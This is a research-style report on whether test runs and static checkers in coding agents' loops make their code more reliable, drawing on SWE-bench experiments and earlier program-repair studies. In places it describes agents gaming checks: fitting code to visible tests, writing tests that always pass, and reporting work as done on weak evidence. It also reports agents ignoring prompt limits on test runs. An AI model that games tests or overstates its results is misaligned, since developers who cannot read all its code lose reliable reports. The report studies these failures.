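# Do tests and syntax checkers in a coding agent's loop make its code more reliable?

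## How a coding agent uses tests and checkers

A coding agent is a large language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing code, running commands and reading their output. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Programmers give these agents tasks ranging from one-line fixes to whole programs, and do not always read all the code the agents write.

A coding agent can run some of the same commands that human programmers have long used to check their work. A test runs a piece of the program and compares the result with an expected value, while a static checker inspects the code without running it. Both produce text that goes back to the model, which can then revise the code. Researchers use the term "execution feedback" for the output from running code, such as test results, error messages and printed values. They disagree about how much it helps, and in particular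 about whether code that an agent has checked and revised is more reliable than code it writes in one attempt.

### One pass through the loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To work on a code base, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something. For a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each one lengthens the prompt, and when the prompt nears the limit of what the model can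 take in, the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

Anthropic gives an example for Claude Code in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one source file. The model first runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source file, and runs the tests again. All three now pass. The model then writes a short message reporting the fix, and the loop ends because that message contains no tool call.

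A static checker, if the agent has one, usually runs between the edit and the tests. The model reads the request, edits a file, fixes any problems the checker reports, runs the tests, reads the output, and then either edits again or stops. The model usually has to request each check, but a harness can also run one automatically. For example, Anthropic offers plugins for Claude Code that analyse the code after every edit and return type errors, missing imports and syntax errors to the model.

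On larger jobs, the agent repeats these steps many times. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 8.8 test runs per task across 7,745 public records of agents repairing bugs.

### Who decides when to stop

By default, the model decides when its work is finished. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, and the harness does not check whether the message is true. Anthropic tells users that Claude "stops when the work looks done", and if the model has no check to run, it can judge only by that appearance. A test suite gives it better evidence, but an agent can still stop while a test is failing or without having run any tests.

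Users can make stopping depend on a check. In Claude Code, they can install a script called a Stop hook, which runs whenever the model tries to finish and sends it back to work if the check fails. After eight blocks in a row, the harness overrides the hook and ends the turn.

A user can also set a goal, such as making every test in a certain folder pass. After each turn, a second, smaller model judges whether the agent has reached the goal. According to Anthropic, this second model judges only from what the first model has brought into the conversation and does not run commands or open files, so if the agent ran only half the tests, it has only those results. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* describes a similar mode in Codex, in which the agent works for hours if necessary and stops when it is confident that it has met the condition.

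Some runs end for reasons unrelated to code quality. The user can interrupt at any point, and a cap on turns or spending can stop the agent before it finishes. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends combining a cap with a target that a machine can count, such as a number of passing tests. The choice of target matters a good deal because the agent will work until it reaches that target and has no reason to go further.

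### What each kind of check can detect

Take an invented example. A shop wants its website to show the average of its customers' ratings as a whole number. Halves should round up, and a product with no ratings should show 0. An agent writes this function in the programming language Python:

```python
def average(ratings: list[int]) -> int:
    return round(sum(ratings) / len(ratings))
```

The first line declares that the function takes a list of whole numbers and returns a whole number. The second adds up the ratings, divides by the number of ratings, and rounds the result.

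If the agent had left off the final bracket, a syntax checker would report an unclosed bracket and the line it is on. A syntax checker tests whether code follows the grammar of the language, which takes less computation than almost any other check. It doesn't test whether the code does what it is meant to do.

Now suppose the brackets are right, but another file collects the ratings from a web form as text and passes the function the strings "4" and "5" instead of the numbers 4 and 5. The grammar is fine, so a syntax checker would miss the mistake. A type checker compares the kind of value a function declares with the kind it receives, and reports the mismatch without running the program. Python ignores these declarations when it runs a program, so without a type checker the mistake would surface only when a test or a customer reached that line and the addition failed. But a type checker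 depends on the declarations, and many Python projects have few of them.

The function above also has a real fault. It crashes on an empty list because it divides by the list's length, which is zero. The type checker doesn't report this, since an empty list is a valid list of whole numbers. A test that calls the function with an empty list and expects 0 exposes the fault, and its output shows the error and the line, but somebody has to think of testing that case.

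The rounding is wrong too. Python's `round` takes an exact half to the nearest even number. Ratings of 2 and 3 average 2.5, and the function returns 2 where the shop wanted 3. The code parses, the types match and nothing crashes. A test with ratings of 4 and 4 passes. Even a test that involves a half can pass, because ratings of 3 and 4 average 3.5, which rounds to 4 under either rule. Unless someone tests a case like 2 and 3, the error gets past every check described so far. The shop's rule about halves appears only in its request, so no general-purpose tool can work it out from the code.

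Two further kinds of static checker turn up in the experiments. Linters look for untidy or suspicious patterns, such as a variable that the program never uses. Security analysers look for patterns that attackers are known to exploit, such as pasting a user's input straight into a database command. Both apply general rules to code whose purpose they have no information about, and false alarms are common, as Ge, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models*, point out. (Vibe coding is the practice of judging generated code by its results without reading it line by line.)

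### Visible, hidden, reference and own tests

A test checks only what its author wrote it to check, so researchers studying coding agents have to be careful about who wrote the tests and which ones the agent could run.

Visible tests are those the agent can run while it works. Hidden tests are those the experimenters keep back and use only to grade the finished code. They do this to catch fitting to the tests, which means writing code that passes the visible tests without meeting the requirement behind them, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, if a visible test uses ratings of 2 and 3, the agent can add a line that returns 3 for exactly that list. The function will still get 4 and 5 wrong, and a hidden test with those ratings would expose the error.

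Tests also differ in who wrote them. Reference tests, which papers often call oracle tests, are tests that experimenters have good grounds to trust as describing the required behaviour, usually because the project's developers wrote them. An experimenter may show them to the agent or hide them. Own tests are the ones the agent writes during the task, and they can repeat its misunderstanding. For example, an agent that wrongly assumed the shop wanted ordinary Python rounding could write a test expecting 2 for ratings of 2 and 3, and the wrong code would pass it. If the agent then reports the job as finished but the code fails the hidden tests, the result is a silent miss.

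Graders check bug fixes with two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and must pass after it, while pass-to-pass tests pass before the fix and must still pass after it. For the crash on the empty list, a fail-to-pass test calls the function with no ratings and expects 0, and a pass-to-pass test checks that ratings of 4 and 4 still give 4. If an agent stopped the crash by returning 0 for every list, its code would pass the first test but fail the second. That failure would reveal a regression, meaning behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it.

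### SWE-bench Verified

Many of the experiments use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with hidden tests taken from the project itself. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how OpenAI selected the set from the original SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023. Ninety-three software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers assigned to each task. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem, such as a vague description or a test that would reject valid solutions. This removed 68.3% of the tasks.

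In one of the tasks that survived, a function in SymPy, an algebra library, crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The fail-to-pass test runs the function on that expression and checks that it returns the right result. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project as it was before the developers' fix. It can run the tests already in the project, but the tests that came with the fix are hidden from it. Most of these experiments report the resolve rate, which is the share of tasks on which the agent's change passes all the hidden tests, both fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass.

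Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 87% are bug fixes and that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. The screeners judged that an experienced engineer who knew the code could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. For tasks rated at under 15 minutes, the developers' own fixes changed five lines on average. Results on this benchmark are therefore mainly evidence about short repairs to well-known Python code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, citing faulty tests and signs that models had been trained on the answers (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

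Evaluators also have to stop agents from looking up the answer. According to the methodology notes in its *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the part of the project's history that came after the issue, because it contains the human solution. Epoch AI also tells the model in the prompt not to modify the tests. If the model exceeds a limit on the amount of text it can process, the harness submits its work as it stands.

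### What counts as reliable

In this report, code is reliable if it passes the hidden tests, doesn't break anything that worked before, and keeps working when later work builds on it.

The resolve rate measures the first of these directly, but hidden tests can miss bugs too. If their author never thought of ratings of 2 and 3, the wrong rounding also passes the grader. The resolve rate only partly covers regressions. In SWE-bench Verified, the grader runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, as Brand and Denain note, so an agent can break something in a distant part of the project and still pass.

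The resolve rate does not measure how well code holds up under later work, because each task ends when the code is graded. Suppose three pages of the shop's website call the averaging function, and all three crash when a product has no ratings. An agent could leave the function alone and add a check for the empty list to each page. The three pages would then work and pass their tests. But if a second agent later adds a fourth page that calls the same function without the check, that page will crash in the same way. To measure that kind of failure, an experimenter has to keep the code after grading it and set further tasks that build on it.

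## Four views on whether the checks help

Many people who build with agents think it is safe to delegate code to them only if there are checks. Some researchers reply that strong models get most of their fixes right by reading the code, and that running it helps too little to justify the resources it uses. Others warn that an agent will work towards passing the tests instead of doing the task it was given. A fourth group thinks a check helps only if it comes from outside the agent's own work.

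### Checks make delegated code dependable

The companies that sell coding agents tell their users to supply checks. Anthropic calls a check that Claude can run "the difference between a session you watch and one you walk away from", because without one the user has to find every mistake. Anthropic's training page *Give Claude a feedback loop* adds that an agent that runs the check itself can correct a fault before an engineer sees the code. In traditional development, automated tests report a fault minutes after the change, and a human tester may report it days later.

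This matters more as people delegate more work to agents. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied the writings of four early adopters from 2025 and then surveyed developers in 2026. By 2026, agents were doing more of the work, but humans were still accountable for the result. Developers who haven't read all the code they are accountable for need another reason to trust it.

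*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) goes further, based on the experience of an OpenAI team that built a product entirely with Codex. Telling the agent to try harder when it failed almost never helped, so the engineers worked out what it lacked and had Codex build that. They gave it ways to start the application, operate it through a browser and search its logs. They also turned the project's design rules, such as which parts of the code may depend on which, into linters, and put repair instructions for the agent in the error messages. A linter applies a rule to every change, including a rule the agent might overlook in a long document. The evidence is one team's experience with its own company's agent, with no comparison team working without the checks. Lopopolo also says the team does not know whether the structure of such a code base will stay coherent over years.

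The programmer and blogger Simon Willison supports the aim but sees a difficulty. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026), he asks how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the code and the tests. He describes a team at the software company StrongDM that forbids people to write or review code. The team saw that agents' tests are useless if the agents cheat, for instance by writing a test that always passes. So it writes "scenarios" that describe what a user should be able to do with the software, and often stores them outside the code base, where the coding agents can't see them. Willison compares this to hiring an outside team of testers.

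The idea that a model should run its code and revise it is older than these products. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) based its method on how people program. Programmers seldom get code right at the first attempt, so they look at what it does and change it rather than throw it away. Earlier systems had either trained a separate model to make repairs or generated dozens of programs and picked the best. Chen and colleagues instead put a few worked examples in the prompt, which led an ordinary model to write a program, run it, explain it in plain language and revise it. The cycle ended when the feedback indicated that the program was correct or when the model ran out of turns.

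They tried this on two sets of problems that came with tests, one on translating C++ into Python and one on writing short Python functions. Accuracy rose by up to 12%. On a set of database queries without tests, it rose by 2 to 3%. The translation results need some caution because the prompt for each problem included all ten tests the code had to pass. For the Python functions, the prompt included one of the three tests.

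In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model write up to six tests of its own and run its program against them. After a failure, the model wrote a short note on what had gone wrong and read it before its next attempt. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4 solved 80% in a single attempt and 91% with this method.

On MBPP, the set of Python functions that Chen and colleagues also used, the same method lowered GPT-4's score from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests the model wrote. Of the programs that passed these tests, 16% were wrong on MBPP, against about 1% on HumanEval. The loop ends when a program passes, so the model can't correct a wrong program that does.

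They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered, using 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full method solved 68%. With the notes but no tests, the score fell to 52%, because the model could not tell when a program was right and went on to damage working code. With the tests but no notes, the score was 60%, the same as GPT-4 alone. Each eight-point gap is only four problems, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the effects are. Still, they suggest that a model needs both a signal that something is wrong and some understanding of why.

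### Strong models gain little from running code

By 2024, researchers had built many agents that could explore a project, run its tests and choose their own next steps. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) questioned the value of this freedom, arguing that the models of the time often misused their tools, chose poor next steps and could not tell misleading output from useful output. An agent might spend 30 or 40 turns on one bug, with each turn building on the last. A mistake in an early turn could spoil all the later ones, and a programmer would struggle to find it.

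Their own system follows a fixed sequence. The model names the files most likely to contain the bug, narrows these down to functions and lines, and then writes 40 candidate patches (proposed changes to the code). It also writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. The software around the model then runs the project's existing tests on every patch and keeps the patches that break the fewest. Among those, it gives priority to patches that pass the reproduction test, and it submits the one the model produced most often. The model never revises a patch in response to test results.

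Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 bugs (32%) in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, at an average cost of $0.70 per bug. No open-source agent did better at the time. The open-source SWE-agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 23% at $1.62 per bug. Some commercial systems fixed more, up to 43%.

These results are evidence against letting the model decide its own next steps, but not against tests, since Agentless used tests to choose its answer. The tests it wrote were poor, however. It produced 213 that reproduced the reported bug, and the developers' own fix passed only 94 of them. Xia and colleagues attribute part of this to bug reports that leave out information, and they reduced the effect of the poor tests by running the project's existing tests first.

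Two years later, Lin and colleagues returned to the question with much stronger models. They point out that Agentless removed both the loop and the model's freedom to run code, so its success cannot show which of the two an agent can do without. They think an agent benefits from reading and editing over many turns, but may not need to run the project's code while doing so. In their experiments, agents told not to run tests fixed nearly as many bugs as agents that could run them freely.

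Their case rests on the money, time and work that the checks require, as well as on results. The model has to write each command and read its output, which uses tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. A full test suite can take from minutes to hours to run. Somebody also has to maintain a working installation of every project, with the right version of the language and all the other software it needs, and redo this work for each release.

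Lin and colleagues argue that a strong model gets little in return for running code. It usually finds the faulty file by reading, so it learns nothing new from reproducing the bug. Many of its fixes are right at the first attempt, and a passing test only confirms them. When a fix is wrong, the tests the agent chooses to run often pass anyway. Long test logs can also displace code from the model's limited context. Lin and colleagues call execution feedback "a double-edged sword" and recommend that agents run code only when they expect to learn enough from it. They limit their conclusion to SWE-bench-style repairs and say that running code may matter more for making a program faster or finding security holes.

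Stronger models don't always gain less from the checks, because a model has to be good enough to use the feedback as well as make mistakes that the feedback reveals. In the Reflexion experiments, GPT-4, one of the strongest models then available, improved on HumanEval, while StarChat, a much weaker model, scored 26% with or without the method.

### The checks become the target

Researchers building tools for automatic program repair ran into the problem of fitting to the tests years before language models could program. The best known of these tools, GenProg, took a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which failed. It made many small changes, deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the program, until every test passed. The tests were its only information about what the program was supposed to do.

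GenProg's developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects, and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE, had comparable published results. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the three tools' patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

They first checked whether the patched programs gave the right output on the tests the tools had used. For 37 of GenProg's 55 defects, none of the patched programs did. The scripts that judged the patches were at fault. Some checked only the exit code, a number a program returns when it ends, and accepted a zero, which normally means no error occurred. A program could therefore pass while printing the wrong answer.

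Qi and colleagues then checked whether the remaining patches fixed the defects. GenProg had correctly repaired 2 of the 105 defects, AE had repaired 3, and RSRepair had repaired 2 of the 24 it was tried on. Most of the other patches that passed only removed part of the program. Of 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on every test, 104 amounted to a single deletion or a single added line that made a function or the whole program stop early. Some opened new security holes or removed features that users wanted.

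They also built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, as many as AE and more than GenProg's 18. Three of its repairs were correct, no fewer than the other tools produced.

Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the problem with a second set of tests in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, published the same year. They collected 998 faulty versions of small C programs that students had written for an introductory course. For each assignment, the instructor had written one test suite from the requirements, and the researchers had generated another, mostly with software, to exercise every branch of a model solution. They had GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) build patches with the instructor's tests, then graded those patches with the generated tests.

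Every patch passed all the tests used to build it, but the median patch passed 75% of the tests held back. Patches built with only some of the instructor's tests did worse than those built with all of them, and patches built with the generated tests did worse than those built with the instructor's. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break working behavior than to fix a bug.

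The students' own fixes also fitted the instructor's tests better than the generated tests, even though the students could see only how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, not the tests themselves. Smith and colleagues found that the tools did no worse than these beginners. So code can fit the tests even when its writer doesn't intend to cheat and can't see them.

Unlike GenProg, coding agents read the request as well as the tests, and they can write code that appears nowhere in the program. Both differences ought to help. When Qi and colleagues gave GenProg better tests, it produced no patches, and one explanation they offer is that it could not make the right change. An agent with better tests may well write the right code. The 2015 failure rates are therefore weak evidence about today's agents.

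However, the reasoning about test suites still applies. Qi and colleagues observed that tests good enough for human developers may not be good enough for a machine with less knowledge of the context. Few programmers would fix the shop's averaging function by deleting it, so a test suite written for programmers may not check that the function still exists.

### Only an independent check helps

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, build on both of these 2015 studies but attribute the problem to who writes the test. Their example is a bug that appears only when a function receives an empty list, like the crash in the shop's averaging function. An agent that overlooks the empty list when it edits the function may also leave it out of its test. Asking the same agent for more tests may not help, because it can overlook the empty list in those too.

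They write this as (*p*, *E*) ~ π(· | *x*), where *x* is the task, *p* is the patch and *E* is the evidence the agent gathers about the patch. The formula means that one model, π, produces both the patch and the evidence in one run. If the model misreads the task, the mistake can affect the patch, the evidence and the decision to stop.

Their remedy is to split the work between two agents. A test agent sees the issue and the original code, but not the attempted repair, and writes a test. The harness confirms that the test fails on the original code, then freezes the test. A repair agent revises the code using the test's output but cannot edit the test. If it judges the test to be wrong, it can still submit a patch that fails the test. Tao and colleagues caution that the agents are independent only in having separate contexts and different permissions, and can still misread the issue in the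 same way. The tests made repairs better or worse depending on which model wrote them.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, focus on mistakes that nobody catches when agents work unattended, so that the next job builds on faulty code. They conclude that agents are "only as reliable as the checks they can reach", and they blame mistakes the agent has no way of noticing more than the quality of the code. In their experiments, code that had passed an outside check was nearly as good a base for further work as code written by humans.

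The two papers differ on where an independent check can come from. Tao and colleagues think a second agent can provide one if it is trained to. Cuadron and Gupta found that models reviewing finished code were barely better than chance at telling correct code from incorrect code, so they trust external checks more. But judging code by reading it is a different task from writing and running a test, so both papers could be right.

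### Where the views agree and where they part

These views are largely compatible. Lin and colleagues studied short repairs in which the agents chose their own tests. If those tests tend to share the agent's mistakes, running them will add little, as Tao and colleagues would also expect. Neither result is evidence against a good test suite that somebody else wrote. Supporters of the loop also accept part of the argument for independent checks. Anthropic's training page recommends a final check by a second agent with a fresh context, so that the assumptions behind the code do not bias the verdict. StrongDM's scenarios serve a similar purpose.

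The danger that the 2015 studies exposed remains even when the tests are independent. Freezing a test stops an agent from weakening it, but the agent can still write code that does only what the test checks. Even a hidden test loses some of its value if the agent repeatedly learns its result, as the students did.

The remaining disagreements are largely about facts that experiments can settle:

- Does running code make the result more often correct? The advice from Anthropic assumes so, while Lin and colleagues expect little difference when a strong model makes a short repair.
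- Who should write the tests? Reflexion relied on the model that wrote the code, ExecCritic uses a separate agent, and StrongDM keeps its scenarios away from the coding agents.
- How much does the message have to say? Lopopolo puts repair instructions into error messages, whereas Cuadron and Gupta report gains from a bare statement that the work failed.
- What do static checkers add? They are central to the way Lopopolo's team works, but the research behind the other views is almost entirely about tests.
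- What does a pass prove? An agent that works until its check passes treats a pass as the end of the job. For Qi and colleagues, it shows only that the code gives the right output in the cases tested.
- How often do agents fit their code to the tests? A model that understands the request has less need to do so than GenProg had, but it can also find more ways of doing it.
- Do errors accumulate? Lopopolo considers corrections cheap and has agents clean up the code continually. Cuadron and Gupta think that agents rarely find their earlier mistakes, so later work suffers.

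## Fixing bugs with and without running the code

In 2026, Lin and colleagues gave an agent the same bugs twice, once with the ability to run code and once without, which is the most direct way to find out whether running code leads to more correct fixes. Before that, they looked at how agents behave without restrictions.

### How often agents run tests

Their 7,745 public records come from four agents and twelve models working on SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, but the number varied widely. The minimal harness mini-SWE-agent ran tests 2.0 times per task with GPT-5.2, while the open-source agent OpenHands ran them 18.7 times with Claude Sonnet 4. Most newer models ran more tests than the older ones, and they tended to run them later. GPT-4 made about 42% of its test runs in the first third of its work, before it had settled on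 a fix, compared with 2% for GPT-5.2. Lin and colleagues suggest that recent models may understand a bug well enough from its description to start editing without reproducing it.

Late test runs also passed more often than early ones. For OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pass rate rose from 42% early in the task to 72% late. This could mean that test results guided the agent towards a fix, or that the agent found the fix by reading and ran the tests only to confirm it.

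In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 records from 19 agents attempting the same 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On any given task, agents that devoted more of their steps to validation succeeded more often. But this comparison controls only for the task, and Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the underlying model was the main influence on both behaviour and results. A better model may test more and fix more bugs without the testing causing the fixes.

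### The same bugs with and without execution

Lin and colleagues tested three coding agents on the first 100 issues from SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source agent OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model. Each agent attempted every issue at five levels of access to code execution, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

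At the lowest level, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers did not install the other software the project needs. The agent could still search, read and edit files, and run one-line Python commands. At the next two levels, the prompt gave it a budget of one or three points. Each test run used one point and each script run used 0.3. At the fourth level it could run anything but had to consider the resources each run would use, and at the fifth it had no restrictions. The table shows the percentage of issues resolved.

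| Agent | Issues from | Prohibited | One point | Three points | Cost reminder | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex | Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex | Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

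For the two commercial agents, unrestricted execution added 1.25 points on average. It helped slightly in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, Codex did slightly better without it.

Lin and colleagues also compared individual results, since each agent attempted the same issues at every level. Across the three agents, the attempts with execution prohibited and unrestricted had the same result in 547 of 600 pairs. In 29 pairs the agent succeeded only when it could run code, and in 24 only when it couldn't. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a model may write a different fix each time it attempts an issue. McNemar's test, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain, showed no significant difference for any agent on either set of issues.

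Claude Code did not always follow the prompt prohibiting execution. It still attempted about 0.8 test runs per issue, and about half of those produced a usable result. Without restrictions, it got about five usable results per issue. To check whether these runs explained why the gap was small, Lin and colleagues configured Claude Code to block test commands and repeated the 100 Verified issues. It resolved 63, compared with 64 under the prompt alone and 67 without restrictions.

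With execution prohibited, Claude Code used 56% fewer tokens on the Lite issues and 62% fewer on the Verified ones, and it took nine or ten minutes per issue instead of 17 to 21. Codex used 13.5% fewer tokens on Lite and about 1% fewer on Verified, with little change in time. Codex already used several hundred thousand tokens per issue, so test output made up a small part of the total. These savings are therefore a strong reason to prohibit execution in Claude Code but a weak one in Codex. With either product, prohibiting execution also avoids the work of maintaining a test installation for every project.

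In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) saw a similar pattern when they gave Claude Code and Codex different sets of tools, each of which let the agents run code. Pass rates varied by less than three points, while costs varied by up to a quarter.

### Why the feedback changed so few results

Lin and colleagues found that the commercial agents edited the code only once in 54 to 66% of cases, with or without running it. When that edit was wrong, nothing the agent ran had led it to revise the code.

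Running code also made little difference to whether the agents found the right file. On issues they failed to resolve either with or without execution, Claude Code edited a correct file in 86% of cases with execution and 85% without, and Codex in 91% and 89%. In most of these failures, then, the agents found the right file but wrote the wrong code. On issues they resolved both times, both agents edited a correct file more than 95% of the time, but this is weaker evidence because fixing a bug almost always requires editing the file that contains it.

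The tests they ran afterwards seldom exposed the mistake. Among failed attempts in which the agent ran tests after editing, at least one of those runs passed in 81% of Claude Code's attempts and all of Codex's. In the shop example, an agent might fix the crash on an empty list, run an old test with ratings of 4 and 4, and report that the function works, even though 2 and 3 still average to 2. These percentages also count attempts where the only pass was on an old test unrelated to the bug, or where a later run failed. A passing run was therefore poor evidence of a correct fix, but we can't tell from these figures whether the agents had tested the right behaviour and received a misleading result.

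Some of the feedback was also unusable. Between 15% and 34% of the commercial agents' test runs after an edit ended in an environment error, such as a missing package. Before the first edit, only about half of Claude Code's runs gave any clue to where the bug was. Execution might have looked more useful in this trial with better installations and better-chosen tests.

To see whether running code matters more for complicated bugs, Lin and colleagues sorted the Verified issues by how many separate places the developers' fix had changed. Where the fix had changed one place, Claude Code resolved 79% of issues with execution and 73% without. Where it had changed four or more, Claude Code resolved 23% with execution and 46% without. They suggest that long test logs may disrupt the overall view needed for a larger repair. But this last group had only 13 issues, of which Claude Code resolved three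 with execution and six without, and Codex showed no difference on the same issues.

### The exception for a small model

OpenCode resolved far fewer issues than the other agents, but it was the only one whose results varied strikingly with the number of test runs allowed. When allowed one run, it resolved 14 Lite issues, about twice as many as with no runs or unlimited runs. It also did best on the Verified issues when allowed one run. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model's context window, which held 65,000 tokens. With unlimited runs, test output filled the window and the agent often finished without producing a patch. It produced patches for 50 Lite issues with unlimited runs and 74 with one run.

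This result is harder to interpret because nothing enforced the budget, and OpenCode largely ignored it. When told it could run tests only once, it launched about 13 test runs per issue on Lite and 11 on Verified, roughly as many as when it had no limit. On Lite it also got more usable results with the stated limit than without it, 5.5 per issue against 2.2. The trial therefore shows that a prompt mentioning a tight budget led to more finished patches, for reasons that remain unclear, but not that a weak model does best with a single test run.

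When Codex was allowed one test run per issue, it stayed close to that limit, averaging about 1.2 runs. It resolved 68 Lite issues under this limit, fewer than with no test runs or with unlimited runs.

### How far the result extends

With 100 issues, a significance test will miss all but large effects, so a difference that isn't significant can still be real. Claude Code's results with and without running code differed on only 11 of the Lite issues. Running code would have had to do better on ten of those 11 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level in McNemar's test, a gap of nine percentage points.

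To show that two conditions are equivalent, researchers have to rule out any difference large enough to matter. Lin and colleagues set that limit at five points, and could rule out a difference that large only for Codex on the Verified issues. Pooling the two commercial agents gives a somewhat more precise estimate. Over 400 pairs of attempts, running code gained 21 fixes and lost 16. If the pairs are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about two points in favour of not running code to about four in favour of running it. A large benefit for these models on these issues is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. Claude Code fixed more bugs when running code in all three of its comparisons, by one, three and four points. A four-point gain is one more bug fixed in every 25, which a team that cares more about correct fixes than token costs might gladly pay for.

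The issues and the developers' fixes are also public, and a model that saw a fix during training has less need to test its own. This would make execution look less useful than it is on new code. Lin and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing the patches each agent wrote with and without execution. Only 24% of Claude Code's pairs and 1% of Codex's were identical, so the agents were not simply reproducing memorised patches. But a model can remember what was wrong with a function and still write the fix differently each time.

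They also point out that OpenCode's model finished training before SWE-bench Verified appeared, and that it too did about as well without execution. This is weak reassurance, because the issues come from the original SWE-bench of 2023, and their fixes are even older. OpenCode also resolved so few issues that any difference would have been hard to detect.

Finally, most of the bugs were small. The developers had fixed 62 of the 100 Verified issues by changing the code in only one place. Newer models have replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and it isn't obvious whether they would gain more or less from running code.

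### Whether training has replaced the loop

One possible reason for the small gap is that models have already learned from running code during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, running tests is a convenient way to produce the score. A model trained this way might learn to avoid the mistakes that tests used to reveal, so later tests would find fewer of them.

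*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment of this kind from Meta, trained Llama 3.1 models on competitive programming problems. The model had up to three attempts at each problem. After a failed attempt, the software around it ran the code on a few public tests and added the errors to the conversation. Private tests then determined the reward, which was 1 if the final program passed every test and -1 if it failed any. A reply without valid code reduced the reward by 0.2.

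Before this training, feedback barely helped. The larger model solved 26.2% of the test problems with three separate attempts and 27.4% when it could revise its code using the test results. It often returned the same program even after a message identified the error. After training, it solved 30.3% with separate attempts and 40.1% with revision. Training improved the programs it wrote without feedback, but its larger effect was to raise the benefit of feedback from about one percentage point to about ten.

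Gehring and colleagues then tested whether the trained models used the content of the feedback or only benefited from more attempts. When they replaced the real feedback with output from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem, the models repaired far fewer of their errors. In this experiment, training made the loop more useful rather than unnecessary.

Tao and colleagues saw the same thing on a smaller scale in 2026, with a newer model and SWE-bench Verified. They trained a repair agent with a reward of 1.5 for fixing a bug at the first attempt and 1.0 for fixing it after a failed test, which discouraged it from depending on the tests. The share of bugs it fixed at the first attempt rose from 61.2% to 68.3%. Feedback from a set of tests written by another agent added 2.9 percentage points before training and 4.3 points after training, with the same tests used both times.

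A version trained on repairs alone, without the test-guided revisions, did just as well at the first attempt (68.7%) but ended lower after revision, at 70.3% against 72.6%. Training with feedback seems to have mainly improved the agent's ability to use it.

Other work suggests that models can learn to do without some of the execution. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict what a command would print, using records of real commands and their output. They then used its predictions in place of real execution to train Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model that OpenCode used in Lin and colleagues' trial. Qwen's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.2% to 55.0%. However, the predictor was given the developers' fix, which helped its predictions.

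*Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) reports that agents can judge whether two patches are equivalent, or locate a fault, by reading code without running it, and that they do so 5 to 12 points better when required to set out their reasoning in a fixed format. None of these experiments compares the same model with and without execution on repository bugs before and after such training, so training is a plausible but unproven explanation for Lin and colleagues' result.

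### Harder tasks and newer models

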